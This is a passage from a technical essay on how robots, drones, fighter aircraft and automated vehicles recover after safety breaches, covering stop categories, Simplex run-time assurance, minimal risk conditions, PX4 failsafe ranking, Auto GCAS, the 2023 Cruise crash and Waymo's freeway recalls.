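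The plain formula accepts this run because the robot begins a lasting recovery at 6 s, exactly five seconds after the first breach. R rejects it because R counts only the first recovery after a breach. R is better for stopping a robot from edging in and out of a patient's space, but it is more sensitive to noise, since a single false reading of 0.51 m would count as a recovery that didn't last.

Chen and colleagues suggest writing G R(φ) to cover every recovery in a period. Taken literally, this formula also applies at 0 s, when the robot is still 0.9 m away. The separation then lasts only one second instead of the required three, so the formula fails before the robot has broken the limit. Keeping the trigger, as in G (d < 0.5 ⇒ R(d ≥ 0.5)), avoids this failure.

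Two recoveries can also be hard to rank. A pair of (2, 5) has better durability than (3, 3) but worse recoverability, so Chen and colleagues treat them as equally good. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) points out that the same reasoning would make (−1, 2) and (1, 1) equally good, although the first means that the machine recovered too late. Chen and colleagues therefore rank recoveries first by how many of the two requirements the machine met, and compare the values only when that number is equal.

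Neither number depends on how close the robot came to the patient. A run in which the robot touched the patient at 2 s would produce the same two numbers as this one, so the no-contact rule needs a separate check.

### Stop categories

For most industrial machines, the recovery action is a stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories:

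| Category | Power to the motors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts it immediately | A fault that makes the controller or drives untrustworthy |
| 1 | The machine keeps it on to brake, then cuts it | A fast or heavy machine that needs controlled braking |
| 2 | The machine keeps it on during and after the stop | An arm that must hold its position and resume soon |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Cutting the power immediately can be unsafe, because a cart without mechanical brakes rolls on and a walking robot falls over.

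A category 1 stop depends on working drives. Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and its motors normally brake it at 1.5 m/s², stopping it in 1 s and 0.75 m. A timer cuts the power after 1.2 s and releases spring-loaded brakes that deliver 3 m/s². If the motors fail to brake at all, the robot rolls 1.8 m before the timer runs out and almost 0.4 m after that, nearly three times its normal stopping distance. A monitor that detects the missing deceleration and cuts the power within 0.2 s would shorten this to about 0.7 m. That is slightly shorter than a normal stop, but braking this hard may tip the load, so engineers use it only as a backup.

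### Switching to a trusted controller

A recovery action can also begin before the breach. In the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a capable but unproven controller drives the machine while a simple, trusted one stands by. A monitor selects which one has control. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, but they don't have to verify the capable controller, so the design is attractive when that controller is a neural network. Simplex is a form of *run-time assurance*, which ASTM F3269 describes for aircraft.

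At each check, the monitor leaves the capable controller in charge only if the backup controller could take over in every state the machine could reach before the next check and keep the machine safe. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup.

For the robot driving at a wall, the backup is full braking at a, and the set is d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds and the capable controller can accelerate at up to a₊, the robot may continue under that controller only if

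d ≥ vΔ + ½a₊Δ² + (v + a₊Δ)²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with both accelerations at 1 m/s² and a check every 0.1 s, this gives 2.41 m. If the monitor instead waited until the robot reached the edge of the set, 2 m from the wall, a check just before the edge would not trigger the switch. By the next check the robot could be 1.8 m away and moving at 2.1 m/s, and it would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s even under full braking. Switching only after the limit is broken, which here means after the robot touches the wall, would be too late to help.

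Returning control also requires a margin, say half a metre of spare distance, or control may switch rapidly between the two controllers.

Like the backup methods for barrier functions, Simplex protects a machine only if it starts inside the set. It also fails if the monitor and both controllers rely on a distance sensor that reads too high.

### Plans that carry their own recovery

In some tasks, stopping the robot does not fix the problem. A robot arm that drops a part on the way to its destination has to find it again. *Robot Planning for Envelope Invariants* (2021), a patent application, describes plans in which a condition must hold from one action to a later one. For example, when a robot picks up, moves and puts down an object, the object must stay in the gripper. The system checks this condition repeatedly inside the robot's control loop, using a camera or a pressure sensor.

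If the condition fails, the arm retracts, locates the object with its sensors and repeats one or more of the actions. When an action hasn't achieved its intended effect, the system instead works out the preconditions for that effect and plans how to meet them. For example, if an assembly step needs a part at a certain angle and the part is at the wrong one, the robot first picks it up and turns it. The system can infer both the condition and the recovery strategy from the type of action, so nobody has to write them for every plan.

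Recovery has looser timing than a safety function. In a typical system, the robot needs a command every 5 ms, but the software that plans the recovery issues one every 20 ms and may miss that deadline without causing a fault. The patent claims set no time limit for the recovery and no maximum number of attempts, so an arm could keep reaching for a part that has rolled under a guard. Constraints during the recovery matter too, because a dropped part may have landed beside someone's hand.

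### The minimal risk condition

The best-known recovery obligation for automated vehicles comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. When the system fails or leaves its operational design domain, either a person or the system must perform the *fallback*. At Level 3, the system prompts a person, the fallback user, to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition itself, by performing a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

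The definition of a minimal risk condition has become less demanding over time. BSI, the British standards body, initially defined it in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". Five months later, BSI replaced this with a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or system reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. J3016 now also refers to a stable, stopped condition.

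A vehicle can usually stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, or continue to a safer place such as a car park. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets minimum control requirements for the first two and gives principles for choosing between them. It does not cover how the vehicle detects that it needs to stop.

The best place to stop depends on how dangerous it is to keep driving and how long the vehicle will stand there. Suppose, for illustration, that driving with a damaged sensor carries 5 units of risk per minute, standing in a lane 4, standing on the shoulder 0.5 and standing in a car park none.

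| Option | Time to get there | Risk if help takes 20 minutes | Risk if help takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.2 min | 81 | 241 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 0.5 min | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Continue to a car park | 4 min | 20 | 20 |

The car park becomes the better choice once help takes more than 35 minutes. If the damage made driving ten times as dangerous, the car park would score 200 and the shoulder would be the better choice in both cases. A vehicle therefore cannot find the option with the least risk without an estimate of when help will arrive.

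### What the rules now require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. The forum adopted the same text under two treaties because the United States, Canada and China belong only to the second. Under the first treaty, the text is still a draft, UN Regulation No. 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

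The UN text uses the term *mitigated risk condition*. *ADS*, an entry on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, shows that delegates were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the text's annexes shortly before the vote. According to proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The guidance calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

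One trigger is a person's failure to respond to a request to take over. The vehicle must then reach the condition by itself, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier of vehicle security software. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want to tighten this requirement. Their proposal for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would end the handover and start the fallback if the person is still not properly engaged when the time for taking over runs out.

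China has a stricter requirement for the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so a system that can only brake in its own lane would not comply.

### Why "minimal risk" can be dangerous

A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station can still be in a "minimal risk condition", which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this condition need not have the lowest possible risk, despite its name, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. The manoeuvre used to reach it can also do harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in San Francisco in 2023.

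*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, a vehicle must perceive its surroundings and choose the trajectory with the least risk. Stopping without analysing the surroundings does not qualify. It may leave the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. The requirement is difficult to meet when the vehicle is stopping because its sensors have failed.

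The definition also leaves open whose abilities set the standard. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the *attainable* condition, which the system can reach given its own limits, from the *expected* condition, which a vehicle should reach given the road and the state of its hardware. If a car has working brakes and steering and is next to an empty shoulder, but its software cannot change lanes, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 defines the attainable condition, although people often use the term to mean the expected one. A developer can therefore satisfy the definition with a less capable system. This seems the most serious of these objections because it weakens the reason to build a better system.

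Regulators have reasons for leaving the end state open, since a rule that always required stopping on the shoulder would send a car with failed sensors across lanes it cannot detect. They could still ask manufacturers to report unsafe stops. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN text, points out that the draft neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires a report when a vehicle stops in one or when a conflict occurs on the way. Another SAE comment, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), maintains that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their domain. It is hard to check whether they did so unless someone records where the vehicle stopped.

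Other definitions require more than stopping. The Nevada Administrative Code (2023) requires a "reasonably safe state", which may include a complete stop. This covers the case of the railway crossing, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. A measurable version for the imaginary shuttle might require it to stop within 60 s, outside railway crossings and junctions, and where following traffic can see it from at least 150 m away.

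### Who may restart the machine

On factory machines, resetting an emergency stop only permits a restart, and someone has to give a separate start command. The reset button should be where the operator can see the danger zone. Without these precautions, one worker could restart the machine by releasing the button while another was still inside.

A delivery robot that stopped for a person can restart by itself once the area is clear, but a vehicle often cannot detect as easily whether the cause of its stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report that the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles (European Commission, 2022) allow a vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is no longer present. They add that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. A car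 that stopped for fog and drove off by itself when the fog lifted could therefore satisfy the EU rule but not the ISO standard.

National rules differ on how a stopped vehicle may start moving again. In Germany, the vehicle proposes manoeuvres for its return to traffic and a remote operator accepts one. If the vehicle requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one. In Switzerland, if the system cannot leave the stopped condition by itself, only a driver on site may move the vehicle.

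Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and for many of them a stationary vehicle cannot easily check whether the reason still applies. For example, it cannot test whether ice has melted by braking on it. Its self-check may also contain no test for a reason that its designers never considered. A remote operator can help but may be responsible for several vehicles, with incomplete data and little warning after a long quiet period. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely under these conditions, though they expect fewer with experience. They conclude that vehicles need outside help, at least while such services are starting up.

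The rules are least helpful when the cause cannot be removed on the spot. Suppose a car has lost its backup power supply and stopped in a motorway lane. It can still drive, but a second failure might leave it unable to brake or steer. The EU rule keeps the car where it is because the fault is still present, even if driving 300 m at low speed would bring it to an exit. Kröger and Brettin want the operator to be able to weigh the risk of staying against the risk of "limping" to a better place, but they find that neither the regulations nor the standards specify how to do this. A British paper for the UN working group's October 2026 meeting lists the duties that follow such a stop among the open questions.

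## Conflicts in deployed robots and aircraft

Stopping a machine can create new dangers. Other traffic may hit a car that stops in a motorway lane, a robot arm may stop with someone's hand underneath it, a walking robot falls over without power, and a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. In the F-16 fighter, a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid the ground can itself cause a crash.

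### Collaborative arms: stopping without trapping anyone

Factories can run power- and force-limited robot arms without fences or light curtains, according to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from the German accident insurers (DGUV). These arms react to a hard contact mainly by stopping. Universal Robots' UR15 manual states that the robot stops if any limit is exceeded.

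Stopping works well when the hand can move away, but if the hand is between the gripper and a table, the stopped arm keeps pressing on it. In the earlier example, the tissue stiffness is 50,000 N/m and the permitted clamping force is 150 N, so the arm reaches the limit when it has compressed the hand by 3 mm. If it travels another 2 mm before stopping, the force rises to 250 N and stays there while the brakes hold. The rule that the arm must stand still after a contact conflicts with the limit on clamping force.

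The arm may also have no power to back away. According to *Safety for collaborative robot applications*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer SICK, a collaborative arm must have a category 0 or 1 stop, which ends with the power off. Someone then has to move the arm by hand. ISO 10218-1:2011 requires that people can move the robot's axes without drive power in an emergency, and that one person can do it alone where practicable.

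Some robot arms have brakes that slip when a person pushes hard enough. Others have a brake release, which frees the joint but may let the arm sink under its own weight onto a trapped hand. Rescuers therefore need to know which joint to release and how to support the arm.

An arm that still has power can free the person in two ways:

- It can *retract*, usually by reversing along the path it came from. In the example, moving back 2 mm reduces the force to 150 N, and moving back 5 mm removes it. The path was clear a moment earlier, but another person may have reached into it since.
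- It can *go limp*, which means that the motors carry only the weight of the arm and its load, so the person can push it away. This depends on the load setting. If the controller assumes 3 kg and the gripper holds 5 kg, the arm presses down with about 20 N.

Both designs give up the simple rule that an arm stays still after it has touched someone. They also rely on the controller and sensors, which may have caused the contact. It therefore makes sense to let the arm retract or go limp only if its self-checks pass, and otherwise to apply the brakes and rely on release by hand.

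The force measurements that the 2025 robot standard requires can show whether the contact stays within its limits, but not whether a worker can get free. An integrator would have to test this by timing how long a lone worker with one hand in a harmless dummy clamp takes to get free, including the time to reach the brake release.

### Walking robots: cutting the power without a fall

Suppose an emergency stop cuts power to a 1.7 m, 60 kg humanoid, which then topples like a rigid pole. The fall releases about 500 joules, as much energy as the loaded hospital cart has at 1.5 m/s, and the robot's head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 s, which gives a person beside the robot little time to step away.

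A controlled sit-down or kneel prevents this fall by delaying the power cut. The robot takes the steps it needs to stop, bends its legs until its body rests on the ground or on its knees, and then switches off its motors. This is a category 1 stop with an unusually long delay. If the humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 0.85 m to 0.4 m before cutting power, the energy a fall could release drops from 500 to about 235 joules.

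If the robot kneels before cutting power, its motors keep running after someone has pressed the button. If kneeling takes two seconds, anyone with a hand in the robot's knee joint is in danger during that time. Kneeling also fails when the fault is in the balance controller or a leg motor, so the robot still needs an immediate power cut, and people have to be far enough away that it can fall without hitting them.

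A keep-out zone provides that distance. For the humanoid, it has to cover the robot's height (1.7 m), the distance it still walks (say 0.5 m) and the distance a person covers at 1.6 m/s during the two seconds (3.2 m). The total is 5.4 m, compared with 2.9 m for the robot arm moving at 2.5 m/s. Keeping this zone clear prevents people and humanoids from working side by side, which is probably one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid. Four-legged robots need less space because they are lower and have a wider base.

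No finished ISO standard covers this problem yet. The proposal for one, published by BSI, points out that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is intended to cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

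ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), with a wider vote and final approval still to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

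The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or hospital. A second part is planned to cover integrating robots into particular applications. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical solution to manufacturers, so the standard may not prescribe kneeling. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer can demonstrate that its robot kneels reliably, but buyers have no agreed test for comparing robots on slopes, under load or after a push.

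### Small drones: several failures at once

A drone that loses its radio link should probably fly home, while one with an almost empty battery should land at once. If both happen together, it can do only one. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, settles such conflicts by ranking the possible actions. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists them in order of increasing severity:

| Action | What the drone does |
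|---|---|
| Warning | Sends the operator a message |
| Hold | Hovers or circles |
| Return | Flies back to its home position |
| Land | Lands where it is |
| Disarm | Stops its motors immediately |
| Flight termination | Turns off all controllers and sets its outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute |

When several failures trigger different actions, PX4 takes the most severe action. If the operator has chosen Return for lost remote control and Land for a lost link to the ground station, a drone that loses both will land. Before most actions, the drone holds for a set time so the operator can take over by switching to another flight mode. Moving the control sticks during this time has no effect.

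PX4 also moves down the list when an action is impossible. Return requires a global position and a known home position, and Land requires at least a local position estimate. With neither a global nor a local position estimate, the drone descends without controlling its position over the ground. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, a fixed-wing drone does this by circling at a fixed bank angle and sinking at 0.5 m/s. A descent from 100 m therefore takes 200 seconds, during which a 5 m/s wind carries the drone a kilometre.

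The operator chooses most of the reactions:

| Trigger | Setting | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lost remote control | NAV_RCL_ACT | Hold, Return, Land, Disarm, Terminate |
| Lost link to the ground station | NAV_DLL_ACT | Hold, Return, Land, Disarm, Terminate |
| Low battery | COM_LOW_BAT_ACT | Warn, Land, or Return at a critical level and Land at an emergency level |
| Leaving the permitted area | GF_ACTION | Warn, Hold, Return, Land, Terminate |
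| Waiting time before acting | COM_FAIL_ACT_T | Any number of seconds, including zero |

Some choices depend on another setting. The recommended battery option also sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get back. If PX4 measures the battery itself and the operator has left the battery capacity at its default, PX4 cannot estimate the remaining time, so this return never triggers and the drone gives no warning. Similarly, selecting Terminate as the response to leaving the permitted area has no effect unless the operator also disables a separate lock, which blocks flight termination by default.

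The boundary needs a margin because PX4 reacts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner boundary with a milder action, such as Hold. The recommended margin between the two boundaries is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2a). For a drone that flies at 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², this is 24 m, plus an allowance for wind and position errors. PX4 does not check whether the operator has set a large enough margin.

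Ranking by severity is predictable, but the most severe action isn't always the safest. Suppose a drone loses its link over a lake and turns for home, and its battery reaches the emergency level 100 m from the shore. PX4 lands it in the water because the ranking doesn't depend on what is below the drone. The operator loses the drone but gets a controlled descent while there is still power. ArduPilot, another open autopilot project, similarly lands the vehicle instead of returning it when there is no good position estimate. Its *Battery Failsafe* documentation describes termination as dangerous and advises against using it in most cases.

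Operators can test combinations of failures in PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, a web page that runs the same code as the drone. The simulation is good evidence of which action PX4 will choose, but not that the action is safe in a particular place. The ranking can also contain gaps that appear only in flight. In *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a discussion on the PX4 forum, a drone's motors stopped in the air because the gentler modes required an altitude estimate, which the drone had lost. PX4 had followed its ranking correctly, but one of the conditions for a gentler mode was too strict. A developer replied that Descend has not had this requirement since version 1.16.

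### Fighter aircraft: ranking the ground last

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Mayer, in *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, puts the losses at 87 F-16s and 69 lives between 1979 and the introduction of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When such a crash is imminent, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It is a form of run-time assurance in which a human pilot fills the role of the unproven controller.

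Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, give its three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system becomes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or impede the mission. There are good reasons to put these two concerns ahead of collision prevention, even though the system's only purpose is to prevent crashes.

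A ground collision avoidance system can override the pilot, so its first priority is to do no harm. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of faulty orientation data, which could cause the system to pull the aircraft into the ground. The system therefore switches itself off when it cannot verify the data. On the F-16, monitors in the flight control computer check that the other components are working before they permit a recovery.

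"Do not interfere" comes second because pilots switch off systems that disturb them, and then get no protection. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore earlier warning systems, which often raised unnecessary alarms. Suppose a cautious version of Auto GCAS could prevent every collision with the ground, but pilots turned it off on one flight in ten. If collisions were spread evenly over flights, it would prevent 90% of them. A version that pilots always left on would do better if it prevented more than 90%.

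Late activation follows from this order. The system should act only when pilots would no longer recover by themselves, and it can wait longer if it pulls up harder. An aircraft that dives at an angle γ with constant speed v and pulls up at n times gravity loses a height of

Δh = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

For a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, with one second to roll the wings level, the latest moments for a recovery are as follows:

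| Recovery | Height lost in the pull-up | Total height needed | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 5 g | 210 m | 335 m | 2.7 s |
| Pilot, 5 g, 2 s to react to a warning | 210 m | 585 m | 4.7 s |
| Automatic, 2 g | 800 m | 925 m | 7.4 s |

A pilot who intends to pull up four seconds before impact would hear an unnecessary warning, but the automatic 5 g system would not activate. The real system continuously predicts the path of a recovery that starts now, compares it with the highest terrain ahead on a digital map, and starts the recovery when the two meet.

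Light aircraft cannot wait as long, since their autopilots generally command less than 2 g. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) nevertheless found few unnecessary activations in 53 test flights with such an aircraft, described in their report for the US aviation regulator, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. They attribute the low number to a choice of several escape routes. For example, a climbing turn can avoid a mountain that the aircraft climbs too slowly to fly over. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software, so they support the idea more than that particular product.

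The evidence for the F-16 system is much stronger. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% at 95% confidence, but test crews choose their dives and fly with working equipment. Griffin and colleagues add that the tests showed the system would have prevented all past F-16 accidents of this kind that happened with the landing gear up. That claim excludes landing approaches, when an aircraft is supposed to get close to the ground.

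Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated and probably several years old. Fighter Sweep describes one save in which the system began to recover a student pilot's aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. These cases are convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up.

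Crashes that the automatic ground collision avoidance system did not prevent are harder to count. The FAA VAIL project overstates the record of the whole fleet when it says that no F-16 has had such an accident since the system was installed, more than eight years earlier. An F-16 pilot died in Michigan in December 2020 after becoming disoriented at night. Older F-16s with analogue flight controls did not yet have the system around that time, according to Asia Times. The system relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, so even an aircraft that has it can lose protection. A fair count would have to separate crashes in which the system was absent, inactive or too late, because only the last two result from its design. The Air Force continues to expand and upgrade the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

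### What the four solutions share

In all four cases, engineers replaced a single fixed reaction with a set of actions ranked in advance. The preferred action needs working sensors, power or control, so each design also has a cruder fallback if these fail: pushing the arm away by hand, letting the robot fall in an empty zone, descending blindly, or leaving the pilot in control.

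## Conflicts in deployed robotaxis

Robotaxis also carry out fallback actions that engineers chose in advance, and these actions can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her along the road. Later conflicts at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, involved roadworks, school buses, floods and police officers.

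### The Cruise crash

Koopman reconstructed the crash from a report that Cruise commissioned, which contains a technical analysis and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, and the impact sent her into the Cruise car's path.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead while the Cruise car accelerates through about 5.5 mph |
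| −2.9 s | The car in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
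| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side of a car, because it clears the lane. The obligation had a trigger and a target state, but it lacked a constraint on the way: the car must not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including under the car. In temporal logic, the missing clause could read

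G (stopped after a collision ⇒ standstill W everyone nearby located)

where W is the weak until, which lets the car wait indefinitely.

A precondition that everyone has been located is stricter than one that nobody is detected. The software last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 s before the impact and then lost her, so a check for detected people could have found none. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked them. A sound precondition would have to account for anyone the car had detected shortly before the crash.

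Waiting for remote help would have delayed the car only briefly. The remote staff connected within 5 s of the impact, about 3 s after the car stopped, and their slightly delayed video showed the pedestrian on the bonnet. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design, and argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified despite any public pressure. The staff also needed an obligation to call the emergency services. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise did so, and a bystander called after two minutes.

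The technical investigators found no failed hardware or software, which suggests that the fault lay in what the engineers had specified. They attributed the car's movement to its mistaking the collision for a side impact, and partly to a map error. They concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. They also found that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

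Quinn Emanuel's review focused more on the other driver and on how Cruise's leaders dealt with regulators. Koopman considers this too narrow. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would clear the lane in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. Koopman worked from a partly redacted report and advises readers to assume the report presents Cruise as favourably as possible, so the report's criticisms of the car's design are probably sound.

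On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, their collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was. Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in this crash. The new software adds the missing precondition for pulling over, but the car still has to recognise what kind of collision has happened. Cruise had little opportunity to show that the new software worked in California, which had suspended its permits on 24 October. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the suspension covered both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

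### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. It owns the cars and updates them itself, so these recalls changed software or operating limits without sending cars to a workshop. For each recall, the manufacturer has to file a report describing the defect and the remedy with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. These reports are the best public evidence of which clause of the safety specification failed, though they give the company's own account.

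| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling them to stop |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down but did not stop for flooded roads |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped after an officer's hand signal |

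The November figures come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the others come from the recall reports. The figures count cars with the affected software and don't measure how often it went wrong. The June figure covers only cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents behind the June recall. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered lanes with active roadworks. According to Waymo, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

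A car may enter a closed zone because it doesn't recognise the zone or because it ranks other hazards above it. If the car doesn't recognise the zone, a rule against entering it never applies, however high its rank. Better cameras won't help if the problem is the ranking. For the Phoenix incidents, Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise the closure. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes but doesn't say how many cars each affected.

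Both can also contribute to the same incident. Suppose a planner uses weighted penalties and assigns a penalty of 2 to braking for a slow lorry in the robotaxi's lane. The penalty for entering the next lane is the planner's confidence that the lane is closed, multiplied by a weight.

| Confidence that the lane is closed | Weight | Penalty for entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | Brake |
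| 90% | 2 | 1.8 | Enter |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | Enter |
| 30% | 5 | 1.5 | Enter |

If the car is 90% confident that the lane is closed and the rule against entering has a weight of 2, the priority is wrong. If the confidence is 10% and the weight is 10, recognition has failed. If the confidence is 30% and the weight is 5, doubling either number would keep the car out, so neither fault alone explains the error. Waymo's real planner may work quite differently, but its engineers could separate the causes in a similar way by replaying each incident in simulation with the lane marked as closed in the planner's input. If the car still enters the lane, the priority order is wrong.

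The remedy addressed both causes and added measures for cars that enter a zone anyway:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned zones in advance more reliably, and remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one.

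Slowing down for a possible hazard fills a gap in the recovery obligations. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, recalled signs, lights and police in the distance and said that the car sped up. Slowing down helps protect people working behind the cones because, with a response time of 1 s and braking of 4 m/s², a car needs about 134 m to stop from 29 m/s (65 mph) but only 26 m from 11 m/s (25 mph).

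Remote help also depends on lower speeds. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 mph. At that speed, a car covers more than 150 m in five seconds, about the time Cruise's staff needed just to connect.

The new priority also adds a risk, because a car that mistakes a few stray cones for a closure may now brake sharply in fast traffic. Ranking construction zones higher without improving recognition would therefore replace one danger with another.

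### Back on the freeway and off again

The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo started updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

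The manoeuvre on Interstate 280 is called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes so that nobody passes it, usually to clear space for work on the road ahead. The police use it to impose an admissible range without a sign, and the limit moves with the patrol car. Maps of planned closures cannot include it. The published accounts don't establish whether the robotaxi failed to recognise the manoeuvre or had no rule requiring it to stay behind the patrol car.

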